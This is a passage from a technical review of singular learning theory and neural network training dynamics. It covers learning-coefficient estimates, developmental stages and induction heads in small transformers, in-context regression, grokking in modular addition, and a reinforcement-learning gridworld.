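### Observations that could separate the accounts

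In both accounts, learning moves from one critical point of the loss to the next. The accounts have different rules for what determines each move, so an experiment to distinguish them has to change something that affects only one of the rules.

| Change to the experiment | If stages follow the posterior | If stages follow the saddles |
|---|---|---|
| Start from much smaller weights, with the same prior | No change | Longer plateaus |
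| Train for just as long on fewer examples | The run may end at a simpler solution | The run still moves on to a lower training loss |
| Make one data direction twice as strong | The network needs roughly a quarter of the examples | The network needs about half the time |

The last row follows from a short calculation for a linear network whose inputs and output noise have unit variance. Ignoring a direction of strength $s$ raises the loss by $s^2/2$. The posterior begins to favour learning the direction when $n/\log n$ exceeds $2\Delta\lambda/s^2$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\Delta\lambda$ is the extra complexity. The time gradient descent takes to learn the direction is proportional to $1/s$, up to a logarithmic factor. If every step uses fresh examples, $n$ is proportional to training time, so the two predictions conflict. For linear networks that start from small weights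 and train with small steps, the exact solutions support the $1/s$ prediction of the saddle account.

No such solutions exist for most nonlinear networks, so answering the question for them requires experiments. Chen and colleagues always trained on 1,000 examples, so their runs do not show whether SGD would stop at a simpler solution if it had fewer examples. The results suggest that it might not, because SGD moved from the plain pentagon to the pentagon with a guess, which has a lower posterior probability given the same training data.

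Gradient descent may also depart from the Bayesian choice because barriers in the loss landscape can trap it but not a posterior. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) develops a Bayesian theory of how attention heads that copy tokens emerge, and compares it with networks trained by Adam. The theory matches training only after the researchers discard runs that got stuck in poor minima. Mingard and colleagues likewise discarded runs that failed to fit the training set. Both comparisons therefore cover only successful runs, and may overstate how often an ordinary run reaches a solution the posterior favours.

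### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Chris Elliott and colleagues extend the free energy formula to this setting in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They replace the loss with the regret $G(w)$, the difference between the best achievable average return and the return that the agent gets with weights $w$. Their version of the posterior is

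$$p(w \mid D_n) \propto \varphi(w)\,e^{-nG_n(w)},$$

where $D_n$ contains $n$ recorded episodes and $G_n$ is the regret estimated from them. The agent's own behaviour determines which episodes it records, so the estimate has to correct for this. It weights each episode by how likely the agent would be to produce it with weights $w$, relative to the weights that did produce it.

Elliott and colleagues prove that the free energy of a region is again $nG_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n$ to leading order, where $w_0$ is the best setting in the region. The proof requires that no episode earns more than the best expected return from its starting position. This holds in a deterministic environment if the network can represent an optimal policy (rule for choosing actions), but it can fail when chance affects the reward. A region around a suboptimal policy must also satisfy a condition on the noise, similar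 to the one in Watanabe's theorem.

They tested the predictions that regret would fall in sudden steps and that the learning coefficient would rise at each step. A network controlled a mouse in an 11-by-11 grid and earned a larger reward the sooner the mouse reached a piece of cheese. In 60 per cent of episodes the cheese could be anywhere, and in the rest it was in the top-left corner.

Training typically passed through three phases. At first the mouse moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Then it took a shortest path to the top-left corner, going through the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Across 25 networks, the mean estimated learning coefficient was 28 (standard deviation 6) in the first phase, 126 (47) in the second and 329 (85) in the third.

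The results agree with both predictions, but Elliott and colleagues chose their settings because these produced two transitions most often. With a weaker penalty for delay, some groups of runs skipped the second phase. A weaker penalty also made the move from the first phase to the second happen later. The formula predicts this because the difference in regret between the phases is smaller, but a smaller difference could also weaken the gradient and slow learning, which would explain the later transition without a Bayesian posterior.

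The agent collected new episodes at every step, and each update used only the latest batch, whereas the posterior uses every episode so far. Elliott and colleagues leave open how the updates relate to the posterior.

An agent that stops in the second phase has learned to seek the corner, though it looks competent whenever the cheese is there or on the way. Elliott and colleagues suggest that such a policy may persist because it is simpler, and a Bayesian learner with limited data would prefer it. It matters whether this account is right, because if the agent is instead stuck near a saddle, it may only need more training on the same kind of data, or a different starting point.

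One gridworld result resembles the Bayesian preference for simplicity more closely than the staircases do. In every run, the estimated learning coefficient gradually fell during the third phase, although the policy and the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as SGD drifting towards simpler representations of the same behaviour. Among solutions with equal regret, a posterior would favour those with the lowest coefficient, whereas gradient descent without noise would stop once it reached a minimum. The evidence is only suggestive, because a small remaining slope could also move the weights, and Cai's experiments show that such a slope can distort the estimate.

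## Stages of development in small transformers

The mouse's three phases were easy to see in its behaviour, but a language model's stages can be harder to see because it improves at many things at once and its loss can fall smoothly while its internal structure changes. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for stages first in the geometry of the loss landscape, in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They estimated the LLC throughout training, marked the start of a new stage wherever the estimate levelled off, and then checked what had changed in the model during each stage.

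### Two transformers and a rule for dividing their training

The first model is a two-layer, attention-only language model, the design in which Elhage and colleagues had found induction heads. It has eight heads in each layer and about 3.4 million parameters. Hoogland and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, without repeating any. Its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so many ordinary words are split into pieces, such as "des" and "ire".

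The second model has about 52,000 parameters and learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. For each input, the researchers draw four hidden numbers $t$ at random and show the model up to eight pairs of a vector $x$ and a number $y = t\cdot x$ plus noise. The model has to predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the earlier pairs. Because every input has a new $t$, the model cannot store the answer in its weights and has to infer the rule from the examples.

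Hoogland and colleagues used Lau and colleagues' sampler to estimate the LLC at checkpoints along each run. They used the same noise sequence at every checkpoint, which made the curve smoother. They then fitted a smooth function to the estimates and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. A stage ends where the slope reaches zero, or where it comes closest to zero and falls below a set tolerance. The boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the logarithmic time scale and the tolerance, but once these are chosen, the procedure needs no further judgement.

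The use of plateaus comes from the Bayesian theory. The learning coefficient is constant while the posterior stays in one region, so a plateau in the coefficient would mark the period between two shifts. Hoogland and colleagues apply this to ordinary training only by analogy.

### From token pairs to induction heads

The procedure divided the language model's training into five stages.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in test loss | Change in estimated LLC | What developed |
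|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Statistics of token pairs |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of position, common phrases |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | Previous-token heads |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Induction heads |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | Nothing identified |

In the first stage, the model learns which token tends to follow the current one. Hoogland and colleagues counted pairs of consecutive tokens, called bigrams, in the training data and compared their frequencies with the model's predictions. The match was closest around step 900, when the average cross-entropy between the two was only 0.3 above its lowest possible value. By then the model was good at completing "des" with "ire" but made little use of earlier tokens.

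To learn longer phrases, the model has to use the order of the tokens, which it gets from its positional embedding, a learned vector for each position in the text. Setting these vectors to zero barely changed the loss before step 900 but raised it afterwards. In the same stage, the model became much better at predicting common sequences of three and four tokens, such as the pieces of "Linux", than ordinary text of the same length.

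In the third stage, two heads in the first layer begin to attend more strongly to the preceding token, and this continues through the fourth stage. Two induction heads then form in the second layer, which completes the circuit. Once the name "Dursley" has appeared in a text, the model predicts the later pieces of the name much better than it did before. The loss at the 500th token also falls relative to the loss at the 50th, a comparison Olsson and colleagues used to measure in-context learning.

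The fifth stage takes up two-thirds of the run, and Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in it. *Embryology of a Language Model*, a 2025 follow-up that uses the same five stages, still lists that stage's main changes as undetermined.

Researchers already knew about one part of this sequence, the induction heads. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported that these heads appear abruptly during training, as in-context learning improves. They also compared finished models of different depths. Models with no attention layers learned token pairs, and models with one layer learned skip-trigrams, which are three-token patterns with a gap. Hoogland and colleagues found a similar progression within a single training run.

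They also found that the induction circuit takes some time to form. Its heads begin to read from and write to a shared part of the model's internal vectors in the second stage, before they show induction behaviour. The characteristic attention patterns then develop mainly between steps 6,500 and 17,000, a fifth of the run. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) describes similar preparation in small transformers that learn algorithmic tasks. These models often develop a partial solution while the loss stays level, but take longer to reach a full one because they learn attention patterns slowly.

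### Stages in which the coefficient falls

The regression model also went through five stages, and its estimated LLC fell substantially in two of them.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in test loss | Change in estimated LLC | What developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts roughly zero, whatever the examples |
| 2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Infers the rule from the examples |
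| 3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Loses accuracy on unusually large inputs |
| 4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Loses further accuracy on such inputs |
| 5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | Nothing identified |

Zero is the best guess for a model that ignores the examples, because the hidden numbers average zero. After the second stage, the model keeps improving slightly on typical inputs, but the estimated coefficient falls by a third of its earlier increase.

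Hoogland and colleagues trace part of this fall to the normalisation layers, which rescale the model's internal vectors and multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. In the third and fourth stages, many of these multipliers shrink almost to zero, especially in the last normalisation layer. A coordinate with a multiplier of zero hardly affects the output, so many weights that read or write it can vary without changing the loss. Each independent direction in which the weights become completely free to vary lowers the coefficient by one half. The model was trained with no penalty on large weights, so the shrinkage did not come from one.

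This explanation is a conjecture. It requires multipliers of exactly zero, but many of the measured ones are only small, and Hoogland and colleagues do not know how much of the fall in the coefficient it accounts for. The theory also does not explain why training reaches the more complex solution first. Lowering the coefficient at almost constant loss reduces the free energy, so a posterior would favour the later weights over the earlier ones. But with so little difference in loss, an ideal Bayesian learner would never have concentrated on the more complex solution. The saddle-to-saddle account does not explain the fall, since it describes networks that become steadily more complex.

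The fall in the LLC was much smaller and less consistent in the language model. Hoogland and colleagues found the first four stages in all five of their training runs. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, trained three more models in the same way and reported that some runs had no third stage because the LLC did not fall.

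A one-layer version of the model also reached its best match with bigram frequencies and began to use position at step 900. However, its estimated LLC fell between steps 400 and 900, while that of the two-layer model rose to its first plateau at step 900. The same change in behaviour can therefore accompany a rising or a falling estimate. According to *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers*, the LLC also falls when attention heads specialise in a small transformer trained on an algorithmic task. These results suggest that $\lambda$ does not always rise when a circuit forms.

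### Measuring one head at a time

The LLC of a whole network does not show which component is changing. Wang and colleagues therefore defined a refined LLC, which covers only some of the weights and can use any distribution of data.

Let $v^*$ be the trained weights of one component, such as an attention head, and $u^*$ all the other trained weights. Hold $u^*$ fixed, and let $L'$ be the loss on the chosen data. The refined LLC is the exponent in the volume law for

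$$V(\varepsilon) = \mathrm{vol}\{v \text{ near } v^* : L'(u^*, v) - L'(u^*, v^*) < \varepsilon\}.$$

Wang and colleagues estimate a component's refined local learning coefficient by running the usual sampler but varying only that component's weights, about 33,000 for one attention head, and calculating the loss on a chosen dataset. The result indicates how much information the head's weights hold about the training distribution as a whole if the dataset is the training data, or about patterns in code if it is computer code.

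The refined coefficients of a network's parts need not add up to the coefficient of the whole. One example is a two-weight network that computes $w_1w_2x$ with target $x$. At $(1,1)$, each weight has a refined coefficient of 1/2 when the other is fixed. The coefficient for both weights together is also 1/2, because an increase in one can compensate for a decrease in the other. Measuring heads separately can likewise miss compensation between heads in a circuit.

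Changing the data can also violate the definition's assumption that no nearby setting of $v$ has a lower loss on the chosen data than $v^*$. Weights trained on general text need not be at a minimum for code alone, even at the end of training. The distortion from a sloping loss, which Cai demonstrated for unfinished training, can therefore affect these measurements too.

### Whether the curves identify the heads

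Wang and colleagues followed all 16 heads through one of the language model runs from the earlier study. The heads' refined LLCs rose together at first and then diverged. The team grouped the curves mainly with K-means, a standard method that sorts items into a chosen number of clusters by similarity.

They also classified the heads without using the curves, relying on attention scores and a removal test. For the test, they replaced each head's output with its average value and identified the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. They then sorted these tokens by the pattern that would predict them, such as a repeated sequence, a closing bracket or a common phrase. This gave two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, two induction heads and eleven "multigram heads", which mainly predict common phrases, with or without gaps.

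The clusters in the second layer matched this classification well. Four clustering methods all separated the two induction heads from the six phrase heads. With more clusters, the methods also paired the two phrase heads that specialise in matching brackets and constructions such as "neither ... nor".

The heads in the first layer separated less cleanly. When Wang and colleagues divided them into two clusters, one of the phrase heads ended up with the previous-token and current-token heads. The researchers chose the number of clusters by eye, because the usual measures of cluster quality did not work well with only eight curves per layer.

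The three additional runs provided a better test because they were not used to form the clusters. Clusters fitted to the original run correctly sorted all but a few of the new heads, even though two of the four runs developed only one induction head.

In the second layer, heads with a higher final refined LLC tended to store more phrases, while heads with a lower one followed short rules such as induction or bracket matching. This agrees with the interpretation of $\lambda$ as an amount of information. However, a measurement that takes less compute gives nearly the same final ranking. It records how much the loss rises when a head's output is replaced with its output on a different input. The refined LLC distinguished one induction head and the current-token head more clearly, but the other measurement better showed one phrase head's unusual behaviour early in training.

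The most convincing result came from changing the data. On general text the two induction heads ended with almost the same coefficient, but on code from GitHub one head's was clearly higher. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They then found that the repeated sequences the model predicted worst without it contained more punctuation and special characters than those affected by the other head.

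The two heads' curves on code also peaked several thousand steps apart, which suggested that the heads had formed at different times. Wang and colleagues checked this by removing each head in turn, and found that in-context learning improved at about the time the remaining head's curve peaked. In both cases, a separate experiment supported a specific claim about the heads that came from the refined LLC.

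### A circuit for nested brackets

The refined LLC also helped Wang and colleagues find a circuit they had not known about. They suspected that heads in different layers begin to cooperate on complex phrases in the third stage, displacing simpler phrases that individual heads had stored. To measure the simpler knowledge, they trained a one-layer transformer, which cannot combine heads across layers, and used its predictions as the target distribution in place of real text.

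At first the heads' coefficients on this target were close to those on ordinary text, but from about the third stage they were lower. Some of the heads with the largest relative decline were developing into previous-token, current-token or induction heads. The coefficients of the phrase heads in the first layer declined just as much, which was surprising because removing these heads damaged phrase prediction throughout training.

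These heads changed which phrases they handled. At step 8,500, one first-layer head predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end of training, a second-layer head had taken over this role, and the first-layer head predicted "ago" only when completing a word such as "Santiago". Another first-layer head initially completed words such as "transactions" and later helped match brackets.

Wang and colleagues tested for cooperation between heads with path patching, a technique that changes what one component passes to another without changing its other effects. They replaced the first-layer phrase heads' output with an average, but only in the input to a second-layer head that closes brackets. This raised the loss on sentences with nested parentheses, starting at the point in training when they expected the first-layer heads to change roles. The effect on sentences without nesting was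 small by the end of training. In the fourth stage, the second-layer phrase heads also began to use more of the first-layer phrase heads' output.

Path patching intervenes on the circuit directly, so it is good evidence that the heads cooperate. The refined LLC guided where to look. The experiment does not show that the geometry caused the circuit to form, and it uses only one training run.

The circuit may help explain the third stage. In all four runs, the LLCs of the phrase heads began to fall after the second stage, even when the LLC of the whole model did not. Where the whole model's LLC did fall, these heads may therefore have been losing stored phrases faster than other parts of the network were gaining complexity.

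### Whether degeneracy drives the stages

The claims about these stages have become more cautious. A companion post to the first version of the paper, *stagewise development in neural networks*, said that in-context learning emerges in ["discrete, interpretable developmental stages"]. The final version says the stages "roughly coincided" with changes in structure and behaviour. It calls the results suggestive evidence of a link and leaves causation to future work.

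Some of the changes cross stage boundaries. Attention to the previous token increases through both the third and fourth stages, and the induction heads begin to connect with the first layer in the second. Approximate matches between changes and boundaries are also easy to find by chance. If a change counts as a match when it occurs within 20 per cent of a boundary, the matching ranges around four boundaries placed at random between steps 100 and 50,000 on a logarithmic scale would cover about a quarter of that scale. Hoogland and colleagues tracked many quantities and knew from earlier work which ones were likely to change.

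The similar LLC curves across five runs show that the stages are reproducible. A more demanding test would be to alter the pace of training, for instance by changing the learning rate, and check whether each change in behaviour moves with its stage boundary.

Even a close match between changes in circuits and changes in geometry would not show which causes the other, because a new circuit changes the geometry whether or not geometry influences training. Likewise, the regression model's coefficient is explained as falling because shrinking multipliers make the landscape more degenerate. The training data could also cause both changes.

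The estimates depend heavily on the sampler's settings. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues set $n\beta$ to about 22 and report a pull $\gamma$ of 100. In a bowl-shaped loss, a direction with curvature 1 then adds 0.09 to the estimate and a direction with curvature 10 adds 0.34, although both add 0.5 to the true coefficient. A rising estimate may therefore mean only that the loss has become more curved in some directions. With the same settings, Cai's formula for a plain slope implies that a gradient of length 0.6 lowers the estimate by 1.7, slightly more than the total fall in the third stage.

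The LLC is defined at a minimum, and Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints are probably not minima. They respond that estimates are stable throughout training if the pull towards the checkpoint is strong enough. They also suggest, without developing the idea, that the estimate may describe a different landscape in which the current weights are at a critical point. Stable estimates are useful for comparing checkpoints, but their stability does not show that they measure degeneracy.

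They also compare the LLC with older measures of curvature. In the regression model, Hessian-based statistics detected only one of the four stage boundaries. This comparison favours the LLC, because the LLC defines the boundaries. The language model offers a slightly fairer test, since its stages also have independent behavioural markers. Wang and colleagues found that the trace of the Hessian detected the ends of the first and third stages but missed the end of the second, and continued to rise after the fourth.

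A more practical defence of the LLC is that it can reveal a change before anyone knows which circuit to look for. Other measures of hidden progress usually require understanding the finished mechanism. The LLC has this advantage whether or not degeneracy drives development, and the bracket circuit is the best example of it.

Showing that degeneracy drives development would require an intervention that alters the geometry and then changes which circuit forms, or when. One related experiment favours the saddle account instead. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* studies how a transformer learns to predict line breaks. The transition came later when training started from smaller weights, as the saddle account predicts. The transition also coincided with a temporary direction of negative curvature, a sign that the network was leaving a saddle. For induction heads, the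 analysis by Muşat and colleagues also explains the timing without the learning coefficient.

### Evidence from larger models

Larger language models learn in the same order as the small one. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) tests how well simple statistics predict language models' word probabilities. In the Pythia models and several others, the frequency of individual words influenced predictions first, then became less influential relative to the statistics of five-word sequences. After the earliest training steps, such simple statistics explained at least half of the variation in the models' log-probabilities.

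Induction heads are important in larger models too. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on predicting artificial token sequences. Removing the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance level and made the largest much worse, while removing an equal number of other heads had little effect.

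These results concern behaviour and circuits, so they do not test the link with the LLC. Extending that test to larger models would take considerable computation. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 GPU-hours to estimate the LLC along the language model's main run, compared with about six to train it. They greatly reduced the computation in later runs by using fewer sampling chains, but it still grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The stages might also be less distinct in a larger model. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that their small vocabulary made the first plateau more prominent, because each token pair is rarer with a larger vocabulary.

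The closest comparison is still Ji and colleagues' curvature study of Pythia-1B, where a model-wide trend accounted for much of the correlation with circuits.

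## When training replaces one solution with another

Training sometimes replaces one working solution with another. Some transformers that learn linear regression first develop a general method, then replace it with one that works only for the problems they were trained on. Networks that learn modular addition first memorise their training examples and, much later, develop a rule that also works on new ones. If a balance between loss and complexity governs training, it should explain both changes.

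### From a general method to a specialised one

Hoogland and colleagues drew new hidden numbers for every input to their regression model. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) instead used a fixed set of $M$ tasks, where $M$ is called the task diversity. Each task is a list $t$ of eight numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The set-up is otherwise similar. Each input contains 16 pairs of $x$ and $y$, where $y$ is $t\cdot x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2 = 0.125$.

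A network can do well here by memorising the tasks. The ideal specialised predictor compares the pairs so far with every training task and takes a weighted average:

$$\hat t = \frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}\,t_m}{\sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{-E_m/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad E_m = \sum_j (y_j - t_m\cdot x_j)^2.$$

It then predicts $\hat t\cdot x$. A task whose total squared error $E_m$ is 1 higher than another's gets about 1/55 of its weight.

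The general method is ridge regression, which fits the pairs by least squares with a mild pull towards zero:

$$\hat t = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y,$$

where $X$ and $Y$ collect the earlier vectors and numbers. Ridge regression works equally well on tasks that training did not include. On the training tasks, the specialised predictor always has a lower expected loss, but it does badly on new ones. The two methods differ most early in an input, when there are few pairs to go on.

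Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that task diversity determines which solution training ends with. Their transformer closely matched the specialised predictor when trained on up to about 64 tasks, but with many more it could solve new tasks, even though this meant departing from the best predictor for its training data. In smaller transformers, the threshold between these two outcomes was about 2,900 tasks, and four times as much training gave similar learning curves.

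Carroll and colleagues tracked two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters throughout training. Every run started from the same weights and lasted 150,000 steps, with no weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights during training). Models trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the specialised predictor, and those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. Models trained on 182 and 256 tasks ended in between.

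With 16 to 128 training tasks, the model approached ridge regression first. Its loss on new tasks fell towards the value for ridge regression, then rose as the model specialised. The rise began at about step 2,600 with 16 tasks and at step 14,700 with 128. Carroll and colleagues also plotted the models' outputs on training tasks using principal component analysis, and these too moved towards ridge regression and then away from it. They warn that this method can produce curved paths from random motion, so they rely on the loss on new tasks to confirm the pattern.

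### How far the trade-off explains the switch

Carroll and colleagues use the crossover formula to explain the detour. The formula gives the sample size at which a posterior shifts from a simple solution to a more accurate one. They expect three patterns.

| Task diversity | Specialised solution compared with ridge regression | Expected course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Much lower loss, lower $\lambda$ | Straight to the specialised solution |
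| Intermediate | Lower loss, higher $\lambda$ | Ridge regression first, then the specialised solution |
| High | Slightly lower loss, much higher $\lambda$ | Ridge regression until the end of the run |

The measurements broadly agree. The loss gap between the two predictors shrinks as $M$ grows. The estimated LLC of the specialised models rises with $M$ and passes the LLC of the ridge models around the task diversity where the detour first appears.

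Above 32 tasks, however, the LLC of the specialised models stops rising. Carroll and colleagues did not expect this, and suggest that the networks may only partly implement the specialised predictor. They also estimated the LLC for ridge regression from models that kept that solution until the end of training, and it may differ for models that only pass through ridge regression on their way to specialising. When they estimated the LLC during training, it jumped near the point where models turned towards the specialised solution for some of the lower intermediate values of $M$, as the explanation requires. For higher values the jump was small or absent, possibly because the LLC was falling overall and this hid the jump.

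The formula also gets the timing badly wrong if every training input counts as an example. With 128 tasks, the turn comes after 14,700 batches of 1,024 inputs, or about 15 million examples. For the crossover to fall there, the difference in $\lambda$ would have to be about 910,000 times the difference in loss, which is roughly 1. After four pairs, for instance, ridge regression has no information about four of the eight dimensions, so its squared error is about 4, while a predictor choosing among the 128 tasks has usually found the right one.

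The difference in $\lambda$ would therefore have to be around 910,000, more than two-thirds of the maximum possible for a model of this size. Even a difference of 1,000, several times the total rise that Hoogland and colleagues measured in their smaller regression model, would put the crossover at about 9,100 inputs, or nine training steps. Carroll and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance to Bayesian learning, and these numbers don't support a stronger claim.

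The threshold is another problem. As long as the specialised solution has a lower loss, a posterior must eventually concentrate on it, but above the threshold the transformers keep the ridge regression solution. Carroll and colleagues consider several possible reasons, including that training was too short, that the network was too small, and that it lost the ability to change late in training. The longer runs by Raventós and colleagues are evidence against the first. The second has some support, since smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) notes that, at high data diversity, limits of the architecture could give the general predictor the lower loss in practice.

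Other explanations for the detour do not use the learning coefficient. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also models the switch as a Bayesian trade-off between loss and complexity, but its complexity penalty falls exponentially as the network gets wider, which matches the fact that wide networks tend to memorise more. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studies kernel methods, which fit data with a fixed set of features. These methods learn simple statistics of the tasks, such as averages and correlations, before more detailed ones. The general solution is a predictor that uses only the simple statistics. A model with fixed features is linear in its weights, so $\lambda$ is the same at every solution and cannot explain why the general one comes first.

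### Grokking and the circuit for modular addition

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so with modulus 12, 9 + 5 is 2. A modulus $p$ gives $p^2$ possible sums, and a network trains on some of them. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small transformers could fit the training sums perfectly, do badly on the others for a long time, and then quite suddenly get them right. They called this grokking.

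Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that these transformers end up with. It turns addition into rotation:

1. For each of a few frequencies $k$, the network represents a number $a$ by the sine and cosine of the angle $2\pi ka/p$, which places it on a circle.
2. It combines the values for $a$ and $b$ with identities such as $\cos(u+v) = \cos u\cos v - \sin u\sin v$. This gives the sine and cosine of the angle for $a+b$.
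3. It scores each possible answer $c$ by

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}(a+b-c)\right).$$

Every term is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo $p$. A single frequency barely separates the right answer from its neighbours. With $p = 113$ and $k = 1$, the right answer scores 1 and its nearest neighbours score 0.998. With several frequencies, the waves all peak together only at the right answer. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) analytically derived weights that do this for a simpler network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that networks with apparently different solutions all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders.

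Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, so they could measure its strength throughout training. They found three phases, in which the network first memorises the training sums, then gradually builds the trigonometric circuit, and finally removes the memorising components. The circuit is therefore already growing while the network still fails on new sums.

### The learning coefficients of memorising and generalising

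If the trigonometric circuit replaces memorisation because it has a lower learning coefficient, networks that memorise should have a higher one. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) tested this at a hackathon in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*. They replaced addition with a random operation, so that the networks could only memorise.

Apart from a constant offset, the estimated LLC of the memorising networks grew roughly as $0.8p^2$, or about one unit per training example, since they trained on 80 per cent of the $p^2$ sums. The estimate for networks that had learned addition grew only as $8p$, twice the theoretical value for a network with a single trigonometric circuit. At $p = 53$, these networks had between four and seven such circuits, but their estimates differed by only about 10 per cent.

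The memorising networks followed the quadratic pattern only up to about $p = 25$. Above that, they no longer fitted their data well, so the two sets of experiments overlap very little in $p$. Where they do overlap, the difference is large and in the direction the theory predicts.

Panickssery and Vaintrob also estimated the LLC during training and reported that it tracked the change from memorising to generalising. A reader of their post objected that no point on the LLC curve clearly marked the start of generalisation, and that the falling training loss could explain the curve's rise.

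In a larger test, described in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Ben Cullen and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 53. The network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their inputs. Averaged over 100 runs, the estimated LLC peaked and then fell as accuracy on new sums increased, although training accuracy hardly changed. The trace of the Hessian also peaked and fell, but it rose again after the network had generalised, while the LLC kept falling.

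Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC of each solution, but these do not predict the fall. For this network, the memorising formula gives a value between about 2,800 and 27,100, and the generalising formula gives about 80,900. The memorising formula also treats the input weights as frozen, while the generalising one lets them vary. The generalising value drops below the top of the memorising range only if fewer than 344 of the 1,024 units are effectively distinct. Cullen and colleagues allow for such a reduced count but do not measure it, so the evidence for a fall comes from the sampler.

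Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC grows in proportion to the number of hidden units, whereas Panickssery and Vaintrob had earlier found only slightly higher values in larger networks.

When two models have different architectures, the one with the lower $\lambda$ is not necessarily the one that generalises. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, compared two models on a wave-shaped function. A wide ReLU network that memorised the data had a lower estimated LLC than a small linear model built from sines and cosines, which generalised. The ReLU network's LLC was low because so many of its weights were redundant.

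### Whether one principle covers both orders

The free energy formula can accommodate where training ends in both cases. In regression with moderate task diversity, the specialised solution is more complex but has a lower loss, so a posterior prefers it once there is enough data. In modular addition, both solutions fit the training sums, and the one with the lower learning coefficient should win. (The comparison has to use the training loss, because a memorising network has a high loss on the full set of sums.)

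The order in which the solutions appear is harder to explain. A posterior that moves from simple to complex solutions as data accumulate would pass through ridge regression before specialising. It would not memorise sums before learning to add, because the trigonometric circuit fits them just as well and is simpler. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their trade-off does not cover changes that reduce complexity. They suggest that terms smaller than $\lambda\log n$ in the free energy could describe such changes, but these terms include the effect of the prior and differ between models. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) applies the theory to all four operations of modular arithmetic and appeals to the same pressure towards simplicity, which does not explain why memorising comes first either.

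A lower learning coefficient $\lambda$ also does not determine how long the switch takes, because the number of examples stays fixed during grokking. Cullen and colleagues therefore treat which solution training reaches and when it switches as separate questions, and use $\lambda$ only for the first.

Lakkapragada also tried to predict the delay before generalisation, using a rule from chemistry in which a reaction's speed depends exponentially on an energy. Lakkapragada hypothesised that the delay is determined by the change in free energy between the memorising and generalising solutions. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, and the change in free energy explained little of the variation in their delays. Lakkapragada counts the downward slope of the fitted line as support, but the formula as printed implies an upward slope if the temperature is positive. A similar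 test on the toy model of superposition was inconclusive, because the direction of the slope depended on how the analysis identified transitions.

The weak result is unsurprising, because in chemistry, as in Wang and Zhu's formula, the waiting time depends mainly on the barrier between two states rather than the difference between them. Lakkapragada leaves measuring barriers to future work.

### Circuit efficiency under weight decay

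Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give a different reason for the trigonometric circuit's success. Their networks minimise

$$L_n(w) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

where $\|w\|$ is the norm, or overall size, of the weights and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the weight decay. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower the first term by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. The second term makes larger weights costly. A circuit is efficient if it achieves high confidence with a small norm, and weight decay gradually favours such circuits.

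Grokking then requires a generalising circuit that is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The network memorises first because that is faster, and training later shifts weight to the more efficient circuit. In a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, the delay before generalisation disappeared when both were equally fast to learn, and the test loss never fell when the generalising table was less efficient.

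The account also predicts that training set size matters. Each new example increases the norm that a memorising circuit needs, whereas a circuit that already adds correctly does not have to change. Varma and colleagues confirmed both patterns in one-layer transformers. Memorising should therefore be more efficient below some critical number of examples.

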